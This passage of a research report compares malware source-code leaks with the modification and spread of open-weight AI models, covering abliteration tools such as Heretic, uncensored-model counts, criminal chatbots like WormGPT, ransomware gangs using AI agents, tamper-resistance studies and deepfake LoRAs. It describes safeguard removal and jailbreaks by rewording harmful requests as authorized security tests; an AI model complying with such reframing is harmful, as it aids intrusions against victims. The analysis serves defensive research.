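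Using the formula also means assuming that criminals work like an aerospace company. A companion formula estimates development time in months as 2.5 × effort^0.38. For Zeus, that gives 18 months and a team of ten, although researchers knew of only one main developer, Slavik. Both formulas also predate AI coding agents, one of which may have written Miasma.

Most specimens are probably much smaller than the average. *MASCOT* reports an average development time of 3.61 months, which under these formulas corresponds to about 1,100 lines of code and less than three person-months of work.

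*Exploring the connection between coding habits and cognitive styles in malware developers* (Vouvoutsis, Patsakis and Casino, 2026) uses the same formula but reports a far lower figure, a median of 0.40 person-months across 463 leaked malware projects after removing outliers. That is unlikely to be the effort for a whole program, because it corresponds to only 183 lines. The study also gives an average of 335 lines for a group of security tools that includes the network scanner nmap, which is vastly longer than 335 lines. The study's figures look like averages per file, so they don't contradict *MASCOT*.

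The effort that reusing leaked code could save has grown over time. According to *The MalSource Dataset*, most malware of the 1990s took about one person-month to write, while programs of the mid-2000s took 10 to 20 and a few later ones took hundreds. The researchers also give a growth rate of 11% a year, which would not quite triple the effort in a decade. That is slower than the other figures imply, so the speed of the increase is uncertain.

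### Copied code and copied flaws

*MASCOT* looked for reused code by comparing the structure of functions, so that renaming a variable would not hide a copy. It traced a DDoS function from XOR-USB, malware from 2009, to another program in 2021, which shows that code can be reused more than a decade after the original.

People who copy code also copy its mistakes. The *MASCOT* team tested this with Mydoom, an email worm from 2004. They took the 20 specimens that reused its code most and searched them for two errors involving pointers, which are variables that hold the location of data:

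| Error | Specimens reusing Mydoom code | All 2,259 C and C++ specimens |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the pointer's size instead of the data's | 65% | 7.1% |
| Following a pointer that leads nowhere | 70% | 30.6% |
| Both | 50% | 6.0% |

The differences are too large to be chance, but the comparison doesn't show that the errors are in the copied functions, because programs that borrow from Mydoom may have other things in common, such as their age. In a different collection, Vouvoutsis and colleagues found some support for the idea that the errors are in copied code: more than two-fifths of the flaws they detected were in code that appears in several malware families.

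Defenders could use such flaws to crash malware or take over its control server. In the published Anubis code, for example, a flaw in the control software could let an outsider tamper with the database. The Malvuln project has been cataloguing such flaws since 2021. Vouvoutsis and colleagues encourage this research but do not support hacking back, because of the legal and ethical problems.

More often, defenders use leaked code to improve detection. Cisco Talos says it helps them write rules that catch new variants early. For ISFB, Boczan recommended looking at the templates from which the program builds its network messages and, better still, at its settings, which differ between variants even when the rest of the code doesn't. Widespread detection can also force developers to abandon their work. Nemes and colleagues think this is partly why LDR4 dropped the unusual file format that had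 made RM3 recognisable.

Some apparent benefits of source code leaks have other causes. Cisco Talos' *GhostSec’s joint ransomware operation and evolution of their arsenal* mentions a free decryption tool for Tortilla, a Babuk variant. Talos got the key from a Tortilla decryption program, so the tool was not a result of the source code leak.

Publishing malware source code doesn't guarantee that antivirus software will detect its reuse either. More than 70 antivirus engines missed some specimens in *MASCOT* that reused functions from XOR-USB without renaming them. VMRay considers the balance between attackers and defenders dangerously uneven, because developing complex malware from leaked code costs very little compared with building a defence against it.

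### Leaks that came to little

The table at the start of this section lists leaks that somebody thought worth investigating. Vouvoutsis and colleagues obtained the leaked source code of 658 malware projects from the VX-Underground archive, but only a handful of leaks have a detailed published history. The others may have led to nothing, or researchers may never have investigated them.

Even well-known leaks can have modest results. Criminals used ZeusVM's leaked builder to create new botnets, but there is no known case of them improving the malware's capabilities. NukeBot, a banking trojan whose author published its code in 2017, may be another example.

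The effects of a leak are easy to judge too early. Nine months after Zeus's source code became public, the results looked disappointing, but by 2020 Barabosch could cite a list of 28 families descended from it. Leaked code can also end up in programs that are not usually considered its derivatives. Nemes and colleagues found that ISFB's developers used a tool from Carberp for hiding several files inside one. They do not say when the developers copied it, so it may have been before Carberp leaked.

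The large collections have their own biases. *The MalSource Dataset* calls its collection "certainly limited and biased". *MASCOT* accepts that its results may not apply to code traded on underground forums, and criminals who sell malware have good reason to keep it off GitHub. Its first search terms also came partly from news reports and the names of famous families, which favours well-known leaks. It discarded forks with trivial changes, which are the typical work of low-skill copyists, so it cannot show how common that kind of copying is.

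Attention to famous cases makes leaks look more productive than they are, while private forks and discarded copies make them look less productive. The malware record is therefore better evidence of what people do with a leak once it becomes popular than of how many leaks become popular. For open-weight models, it is most useful for forecasting misuse of widely downloaded releases.

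## How open-weight models are modified and copied

Researchers can count modified open-weight models because the people who make them mostly post them on Hugging Face under descriptive names, whereas criminals tend to hide the malware they develop from leaked code. Three studies published between August 2025 and September 2026 each found thousands of modified models. Most were compressed versions of models that someone had already altered, much as most Mirai samples were made by copyists.

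### What modifiers do and what it costs

The quickest way to remove refusals is abliteration. Researchers found that a model's refusals depend largely on one pattern in its internal activity. Abliteration edits the weights so that this pattern no longer forms, and it requires no further training. In WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, Noam Schwartz of the AI security company Alice says this used to be a job for a senior data scientist, but now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it. That is believable for small models, but the largest ones don't fit in such a laptop's memory.

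Fine-tuning takes longer. Some modifiers train a model on harmful answers, and others train it on ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. The price is low because modifiers can adjust only a small part of the model. Lin, Li and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 523 uncensored models made in this way and only 39 whose makers said they had trained all the parameters.

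Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for a particular task. Few of the 11,598 uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified seem to be meant for hacking. The descriptions of 413 mentioned offensive hacking, and those of 3,446 mentioned adult role-play. A description doesn't show whether a model hacks better than the one it was made from, so nobody knows how many of the 413 are capability upgrades.

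Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example one that answers every request and one that reasons well. It needs no training, and public tools automate most of the process.

Compression stores each parameter less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary home computer. The model loses some accuracy, but *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes compressed models as good enough for most practical purposes. Hugging Face runs a service that compresses models.

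Lin and colleagues tested how each method affects refusals. They took 12 models made by each method, along with the models those were based on, and gave them all 55 harmful requests:

| Method | Answered by the starting models | Answered by the modified models |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 21% | 78% |
| Abliteration | 13% | 68% |
| Merging | 62% | 66% |
| Compression | 72% | 68% |

Merging and compression changed little because most of the starting models were already uncensored. The study counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as an answer, so some of these answers may have been useless. Even by this measure, the modified models refused between a fifth and a third of the requests, so they were not completely uncensored.

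A model can lose its refusals without losing much ability. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 models in several ways and kept only the versions that had lost no more than 10% of their score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Within that limit, they could still get harmful answers from all 21. When they dropped the limit and sought the most harmful answers possible, one version of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the test. Careless modification can therefore produce a model that complies with harmful requests but is much less able to help with them.

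### Who makes the models and who copies them

The most detailed count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which an AI security company published in September. It covers models posted on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched the site with 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific modifiers. This gave them 17,727 repositories, which are pages that each hold the files of a model or dataset. They then had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the repositories. It discarded 30% as irrelevant and divided the remaining 12,360 as follows:

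| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards or adding harmful behaviour | 178 |

10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. Lin and colleagues used an older model, Llama 3.3, for a similar task, and it sorted 85% of models correctly from their descriptions. GPT-5 is more capable and probably did better, but the totals could easily be wrong by several hundred. The search also missed models whose descriptions contained none of the search terms, and it did not cover other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

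At least 1,055 accounts posted original uncensored models, and 61% of them posted only one. At least 1,011 accounts posted compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that posted originals also posted copies, so the two groups are mostly different people.

Copying is far more concentrated than modifying. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). They may be only two operations, because RichardErkhov describes himself as part of "Team mradermacher". That team takes public requests for models to compress, and its request page has about 3,000 discussions. Some of the biggest redistributors of uncensored models compress almost anything. RichardErkhov, for example, has posted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of which have nothing to do with removing refusals.

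10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but popular modifiers raise the average. Other accounts had made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by one modifier, huihui-ai, or more than nine each. Without huihui-ai, the average falls to just under two.

Companies use the same channels as hobbyists. Venice.ai, which sells access to both ordinary and uncensored models, paid the creator of Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models, to make a new model. Volunteers then posted 73 compressed copies of the model Venice was selling, so people could run it at home.

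Modifiers mostly work on whatever models are popular. The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Most of these are based on Qwen, and 10a Labs attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models. This suggests that the most downloaded releases will also be the most modified.

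### Heretic and the jump in output

Heretic is a program that automates abliteration. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, published it on GitHub in late 2025. Until then, people needed to understand how a model works internally to abliterate it. Heretic lets them do it with a single command, sometimes in only a few minutes.

10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. Modifiers posted about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before Heretic and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. During the later period, the number of accounts that had made at least one original rose from roughly 640 to 1,055. One account used Heretic on models from 72 different families in 79 days.

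Heretic probably caused most, but not all, of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people made about 180 models a month with Heretic and about 155 with other methods, and even the 155 is well above the earlier 89. Some of those 155 may also be Heretic models, since 21% of all the originals in the study carry no sign of how they were made.

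The jump would have been hard to predict from the earlier trend. In September 2025, Sokhansanj found that growth in uncensored models was slowing and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable models to modify. Two months later, Heretic had more than doubled the monthly output of originals.

Like a leaked malware builder, Heretic can be used by people who don't understand what it does. But a builder produces one malware family, whereas Heretic works on many models, including some released after it was written. The research behind abliteration dates from 2024, so more than a year passed before somebody packaged it in a tool like Heretic. Models released later won't have that delay, so their first uncensored versions should appear much sooner. The derivatives of GLM-5.3 can be used to test this.

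By May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU. These figures include copies. Weidmann openly objects to a few companies deciding what an AI model may say, and he sees criminal use as a consequence of models being tools. Uncensored models also have legitimate users, including security researchers whose questions an ordinary model might refuse.

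### Applications grew before Heretic appeared

10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643. Chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each. 10a Labs classed 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

The 25% figure depends heavily on the definition. 10a Labs counted applications designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and also those producing content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review GitHub applications by hand and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 of these, or 6%, to be built for malicious services, and all 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. The two studies also used different search terms,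 and the share may have risen in the time between them. Some hacking tools on GitHub may also belong to professionals who test clients' security with their permission.

Few of these applications seem to be popular. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

Developers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before Heretic, so the surge in new models cannot have started it. 10a Labs credits Ollama, a program with an online library that downloads and runs a model with one command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention Ollama, while those for 14% mention downloading a model directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin models, which are in Ollama's library, power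 30% of the applications.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. AI coding assistants also improved during 2025, which made all software easier to write, and 10a Labs does not compare the growth of these applications with that of AI applications in general. Still, the explanation is consistent with what happened after the Zeus leak, when criminals paid for Citadel because it was easier to use than the free source code.

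### How the count compares with two earlier ones

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | July 2025 | September 2025 | March 2026 |
| How models were found | Links to known uncensored models and datasets | Search terms | Search terms, then GPT-5 |
| Total | 11,598 models | 8,608 repositories | 12,360 repositories |
| Compressed copies | 75% | Over half in a format for home computers | 66% |
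| Models tested | 84 | 20 | None |
| Harmful requests answered | 69%, against 23% for ordinary models | 80%, against 19% for ordinary models | Not measured |

Lin and colleagues used the most elaborate method to find uncensored models. Many models on Hugging Face have incomplete descriptions, but most name the model or dataset they came from. The researchers mapped these links as a network and trained a program to identify uncensored models from each model's description and those of its neighbours. On models whose status was already known, the program was right 99% of the time, compared with 74% for keyword matching. All 84 models they picked at random to test were uncensored.

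The study's definition is broader than usual because it includes models that never had safeguards. The most downloaded model on its list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads, and its French developer released it without training it to refuse requests. The study's download totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their refusals removed.

Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which probably brought in some models with their refusals intact. He tested 20 models with 50 prompts of his own, in case modifiers had trained their models on the standard tests. He chose large and recent models from each family, so the 80% figure may not be typical of the whole collection. Size made little difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

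The uncensored models he tracked had 43 million downloads in total, while one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38 million. The number of people who downloaded them is smaller, because the same person may download a model many times.

The three totals measure different things, so they don't form a trend. Despite their different methods, all three studies found that more than half of the uploads were compressed or packaged for ordinary hardware. The two studies that tested models found that modified models answer most harmful requests, but they don't show how often people make such requests.

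### Why copies outlast the accounts that posted them

A redistributor who compresses a model uploads a complete set of files under their own account, and these files don't depend on the original. If Hugging Face deletes the account of the person who removed the refusals, the compressed copies on other accounts remain, as do any copies on people's own computers or in Ollama's library, which Hugging Face doesn't control. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other sites.

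Deleting a redistributor's account has a similarly limited effect. Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face some time after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says that copies of the account's 936 compressed models persist elsewhere, but does not say how many are still available. Many of them probably are, because Triangle104 was compressing other people's models, which anyone could compress again.

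10a Labs suggests that acting against a few redistributors would reduce availability more than acting against the many people who make originals. The download figures support this in the short term, since five accounts served 61% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. But the effect might not last, because the work is largely automated and new redistributors need little skill. TheBloke, one of the best-known redistributors, had become much less active by 2025, and others such as mradermacher were supplying compressed models in huge numbers.

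Hugging Face has made limited use of its power to delete models. In mid-2025 it acted only when users reported a model, according to Lin and colleagues, and 17% of the models they found were labelled as not for all audiences. In November 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models...* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". Weidmann is already making sure that people could still get Heretic if the big sites removed abliterated models.

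### Training models to resist tampering

Since nobody can recall the copies, some researchers are trying to make models harder to alter. In tamper-resistant training, for example, the developer might simulate an attack and adjust the model until the attack stops working.

The broadest test of this approach is a study that Hossain and colleagues presented at a data-mining conference in August 2026. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had already hardened. They tampered with each model in nine ways, trying up to 40 combinations of settings for each. Then they scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing it was.

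Every model, including the five hardened ones, scored at least 0.74 under the most effective attack. The most resistant of those five scored 0.12 lower than the ordinary version of the same model. But hardening had also cut its score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, and few developers would release a model that had lost so much ability.

The researchers then applied seven published defences to three models. None of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some worked against a much weaker attack that used less training and only 2% harmful data. One defence, Booster, reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings. That might stop someone who gives up early, but a more determined person would only have to train the model for longer.

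These results are worse than the defences' inventors had suggested. Papers on tamper resistance often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. A review cited by Hossain and colleagues found that the best defences withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

Most of the models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter. The study did not include the most capable open-weight models of 2026, but none of its results suggest that larger models are harder to alter.

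Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests, though less than deliberate attacks did. Some people are therefore weakening safeguards by accident, and their models would not appear in a count of uncensored ones. Toh and Jain argue that a developer's safety tests of a released model are little evidence of how safe its derivatives are. The tampering results support this for refusals. Developers could judge the risk better by tampering with their own models before release and testing the result.

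### Filtering the training data

The other main defence, which Hossain and colleagues did not test, is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a July statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, call careful selection of training data "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

The best results are in biology, where several teams have used filtering to greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous topics. But Casper and colleagues report that researchers found one version of it ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so attempts are hard to compare.

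One team's method for filtering training data used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. Fixing a failed filter can take much more, because a developer may discover the failure only at the end of training and have to start again. More capable models may also need stricter filters if they can learn the same thing from fewer examples, or work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

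Filtering training data is least promising against hacking, the misuse that most resembles malware, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also has to happen before training, so it cannot change models that people have already downloaded.

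## How modified models reach criminals and abusers

Thousands of uncensored models are free to download, and 10a Labs classed hundreds of related applications as malicious, but neither count is evidence of crime. Better evidence comes from underground markets, leaked chats and servers that attackers forgot to secure, and much of it shows hackers using commercial AI services. Modified open models are, however, used to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images of real people. People have publicly shared tens of thousands of these models, each made to depict a particular person, many apparently for sexual images.

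### WormGPT and its namesakes

WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, went on sale in July 2023. Its seller advertised it on Hackforums, where Jha had posted Mirai's code. According to Unit 42, the seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters. He claimed to have fine-tuned GPT-J on malware, descriptions of exploits and phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. GPT-J had been public since 2021, about two years before this kit went on sale.

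The claim is hard to check. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers paid for WormGPT and never got access, and that other buyers complained on forums of the same thing. The researchers traced 84 payments to the seller's cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. A subscription cost €109 a month. Even if every payment came from a different person, 84 is a small number of customers for such a famous product. The seller closed the project and blamed media attention, but its online shop was still up in June 2024.

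A seller can offer an "uncensored" chatbot without modifying a model by passing customers' questions to a commercial model along with a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around the model's refusals. Customers see a chat window either way, so they can't easily tell a fine-tuned model from resold access to a commercial one.

Later products that use WormGPT's name are difficult to classify. In September 2025 somebody began advertising a service now known as WormGPT 4 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, which is about what the original WormGPT charged for two months. Unit 42 asked it for a program to encrypt the PDF files on a Windows computer and immediately got a working script. The developers won't say whether they fine-tuned a model or jailbroke an existing one. Unit 42 calls WormGPT 4 purpose-built, but a jailbroken commercial model might have written the same script.

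KawaiiGPT, which appeared in July 2025, is free on GitHub. Its creator says it is a custom-built model and claims more than 500 registered users. Some hints suggest it relies on other companies' models. Unit 42 often had it running in under five minutes, which is quick for a program that has to download a capable model, and one of the creator's updates mentioned Grok and Claude. Rapid7, a security company, says other malicious variants were built on Grok and on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The trade probably includes both modified models and resold access to existing ones, in unknown proportions.

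### What the services of 2023 ran on

*Malla* has the best figures on how models reach criminals, although they are now old. Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, found 14 AI services for criminals and obtained samples of nine of them. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two legitimate websites where people can publish chatbots, and found 198 free chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites.

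Two of the nine paid samples relied on jailbreak prompts sold for a few forum tokens. The researchers identified the models behind the other seven by reading source code, watching network traffic and checking the pages that hosted them. For three services, they also trained a program to recognise each model's style of answer. It scored 87% in tests, and its results matched the other evidence.

| Model | Weights | Paid services | Free chatbots |
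|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Closed | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | Closed | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Closed | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic's Claude models | Closed | 0 | 16 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Open | 1 | 0 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Open | 0 | 2 |

Open-weight models therefore ran one of the seven paid services and 1% of the free chatbots. The 1% figure is weak evidence of what criminals prefer, because the chatbots' creators could only choose from the models that Poe and FlowGPT offered. Lin and colleagues describe more of the services as using "uncensored" models, but they count the two Davinci models as uncensored, and customers could use those only through OpenAI.

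The open-weight models were also worse at writing malware. FreedomGPT, the service that used the Llama 2 derivative, produced code in 90% of its answers to requests for malware, but only 21% of its answers compiled, compared with 67% for EscapeGPT, which used GPT-3.5. No service could reliably attack a particular flaw. The researchers tested 22 programs that compiled and were meant to exploit two known flaws, and none worked. In a survey, 83 people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of those from other sources. Models have improved so much since 2023 that these results are a poor guide to what criminals can do with them now.

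When OpenAI retired both Davinci models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working. FreedomGPT, which used open weights, was still running in March. This is weak evidence that open weights help a service last, since it is only one case and three services that used jailbreaks also survived. But the owner of a closed model can end a criminal service by retiring the model, even without knowing that the service exists. Sellers who want to offer customers years of maintenance, as Citadel's developers did, therefore have a reason to prefer open weights.

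### What people on criminal forums do with AI

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. Most people who had adopted it used ordinary commercial products, not tools made for crime. Skilled members used AI to check for errors and write routine code, much as they had used cheat sheets and programming websites before. The biggest effects were in work that was already highly automated, such as running fake social media accounts, manipulating search results and some romance scams.

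Beginners on the forums got surprisingly little out of AI. They still need some knowledge to write malware with a chatbot, and they can already find scripts and exploits there that other people have made. Unskilled users can therefore choose between leaked malware and AI models, and on these forums they seem to prefer the older material. Hughes and colleagues also think uncensored chatbots matter less as hacking teachers than people claim, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge.

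The study does not cover organised gangs or state hackers, who can do more with the same tools. Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm, but Biasini (2026) later reported in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* that safeguards gave little protection. He and his colleagues at Cisco Talos had collected logs from criminals' computers showing what the criminals had typed into programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Most of the time the user claimed to have permission, and the model complied.

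Both findings could be true because they may describe different people. Someone who gives up after a refusal may complain about it on a forum, while someone who gets results keeps using the program and leaves a long log. Biasini also found that skill made a large difference. Novices produced malicious programs that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while advanced users built sophisticated ones.

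In one case, Talos watched a criminal abandon a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which completed the task. People who worry about open weights expect this to happen. The logs can't be used to estimate how common it is, because they come from programs that use cloud-based models and so exclude anyone who worked only with a downloaded model.

### Ransomware gangs and their AI agents

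By autumn 2026, investigators were finding ransomware attackers who used AI agents, programs that let a model run commands and use the results to choose the next one. In October, SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) described exposed servers belonging to affiliates of those two gangs. The attackers used OpenCode, a free agent program, and paid for models through OpenRouter, a company that sells access to models from many developers. A person gave the agent instructions for each victim and reviewed every step.

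The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that one server logged 8,257 messages in 133 sessions and that the attackers targeted an estimated 62 organisations. When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it to look like part of an authorised security test instead of switching to a free uncensored model, evidently because rewording was easier.

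The attackers in this operation may have used open-weight models, because OpenRouter sells access to both open-weight and closed ones. But the models refused some requests, so they probably weren't ones that someone had deliberately uncensored. The attackers also succeeded because they exploited known flaws in remote-access products and, in one case, because a single reused password gave them access to a victim's private network, servers and backups.

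An affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware gang had a similar experience. The security company CloudSEK found the affiliate's server exposed, with notes for handing work from one OpenCode session to the next. According to IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026), the attacker scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed hit. The attacker succeeded with leaked passwords and an unpatched flaw in Metabase, a data analysis program. OpenCode works with both open and closed models, so finding it on a server doesn't show which kind the attacker used.

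*Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware gave AI agents stolen passwords and let them work towards full control of victims' networks. If the gang had to talk the agents into this, the models probably still refused some requests.

Investigators often cannot identify the model. Bitdefender, a Romanian security company, investigated an attack on a British school by an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang. The attacker paused for 40 to 101 seconds between failed commands, whether the next attempt changed one word or everything. A person would normally take longer over a complete rewrite, so Bitdefender suspected that a model was handling the retries. But Baciu explains in *3AM Hits European Schools* that the investigators never had access to the attacker's computer and could not tell which model the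 attacker might have used or whether it ran locally.

Misuse of open-weight models is easy to undercount. Anthropic and OpenAI can see people misusing their services and publish reports about it, but nobody receives a record of what a criminal asks a model running on his own computer. A victim's logs record the commands an attacker ran, but not whether a person or a model wrote them.

#### The Gentlemen's leaked chats

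The Gentlemen's internal chats are better evidence, because the members were not writing for outsiders. The chats cover the six months before somebody offered them for sale in May 2026. *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026), by the cyber intelligence company KELA, describes members discussing Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other Chinese models for programming. The gang's administrator had used AI to write a control panel in three days, but warned that someone who understood the output still needed to correct it.

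One member shared an abliterated version of Qwen 3.5 and praised its "complete absence of refusals". The file name suggests it came from huihui-ai, the modifier whose models other accounts had often copied. Another member suggested renting computing power and having Qwen sort through hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. An open-weight model suits that job because no AI company would see the victims' files.

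KELA shows that a large ransomware gang knew about uncensored models and wanted to use them, but does not connect one to a particular attack. Ransom-ISAC analyzed the leak and says the gang was using AI for data analysis, decryption and negotiation, but does not make clear how much of this work the gang did with the uncensored model.

By mid-May, The Gentlemen had claimed 328 victims in 2026, about a tenth of the total for all ransomware gangs. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* quotes a report that attributes the gang's growth partly to "a few open-weight models with the safety filters removed", which is a stronger claim than the chats support. The report also credits a steady supply of stolen passwords, a rival gang's leaked chats and the 90% share of each ransom that affiliates kept. Those explanations have stronger support, and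 the gang's members had spent much of their time discussing stolen logins and phishing.

### Malware that calls a model, and servers left open

Some malware contacts a model while running. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a program called LAMEHUG and linked it to APT28, the Russian hackers who had used Moobot. LAMEHUG used the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for gathering information from the victim's computer. The attackers used the model unmodified and sent requests to Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, so Hugging Face could have cut off their access, just as OpenAI could with a closed model.

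A second example, PromptLock, was prototype ransomware built by researchers at New York University. It used the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models to write its code. The security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock in August 2025, three weeks after OpenAI released the model, and its origin became known only later. The case shows how quickly someone could build such a program, but it isn't evidence of how quickly criminals did so.

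Criminals can also use open-weight models on other people's computers, at the owners' expense. In January 2026, SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries that ran Ollama and accepted requests from anyone on the internet. Almost half let the model use tools, for example to run code or contact other services. On 201 of the computers, the researchers found instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards.

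Mirai exploited a similar situation, in which many owners left devices open without realising it. The figure counts servers exposed at some point during 293 days, though, so fewer were open at any one time, and criminals may never have accessed most of them. They certainly accessed some. Pillar Security, an AI security company, reported in the same month that criminals were searching for exposed AI servers and reselling access to them.

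None of these cases shows that criminals needed an open-weight model. LAMEHUG's developers could probably have used a closed one, and the INC and Gentlemen affiliates got what they wanted by rewording their requests. So far, uncensored text models seem to add little risk in hacking, mainly because the safeguards on commercial models have been easy to get around. That risk would grow if AI companies became better at refusing and banning criminals, since more criminals would then have a reason to switch to uncensored models.

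### Add-ons for making images of real people

Open image models have a much clearer record of misuse. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied modified models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and on Hugging Face. Most of the modifications were LoRAs, small files of extra weights that a user loads alongside an image model. A LoRA can enable the model to reproduce a painting style or a particular person's likeness. Some creators made a LoRA of a person from as few as 20 photographs in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

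The researchers first collected all 34,439 models that Civitai users had tagged "Celebrity". These were downloaded almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. LoRAs made up 80% of the models. The tag is misleading, since one model depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women.

They then examined two families of open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, in more detail. They left out rarely used models and plain copies, and judged the remaining 15,349 by their names and descriptions:

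| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Modified models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Of these, on Civitai | 799 | 1,085 |
| Of these, on Hugging Face | 11 | 186 |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. It is harder to tell how many of the models people used to make sexual images, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people and creators therefore had a reason not to advertise them. Of the models tagged "Celebrity", 14.5% were also tagged "sexy", and far fewer had tags such as "nude". Many descriptions were more suggestive than the tags, and some models depicted performers in adult films. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images with the models.

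The number of new deepfake models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. By then, 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people. The timing suggests a better base model led to more abuse within weeks, although the monthly figures can't rule out other causes.

A small group made many of the models. Of the 2,804 accounts that contributed to the "Celebrity" collection, half had uploaded only one model, while one account had uploaded 975. Few seem to have done it for money. Civitai users could tip creators, but the tips for all these models totaled only about $1,500, a small fraction of WormGPT's revenue over two months.

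#### Why these resemble forks of malware

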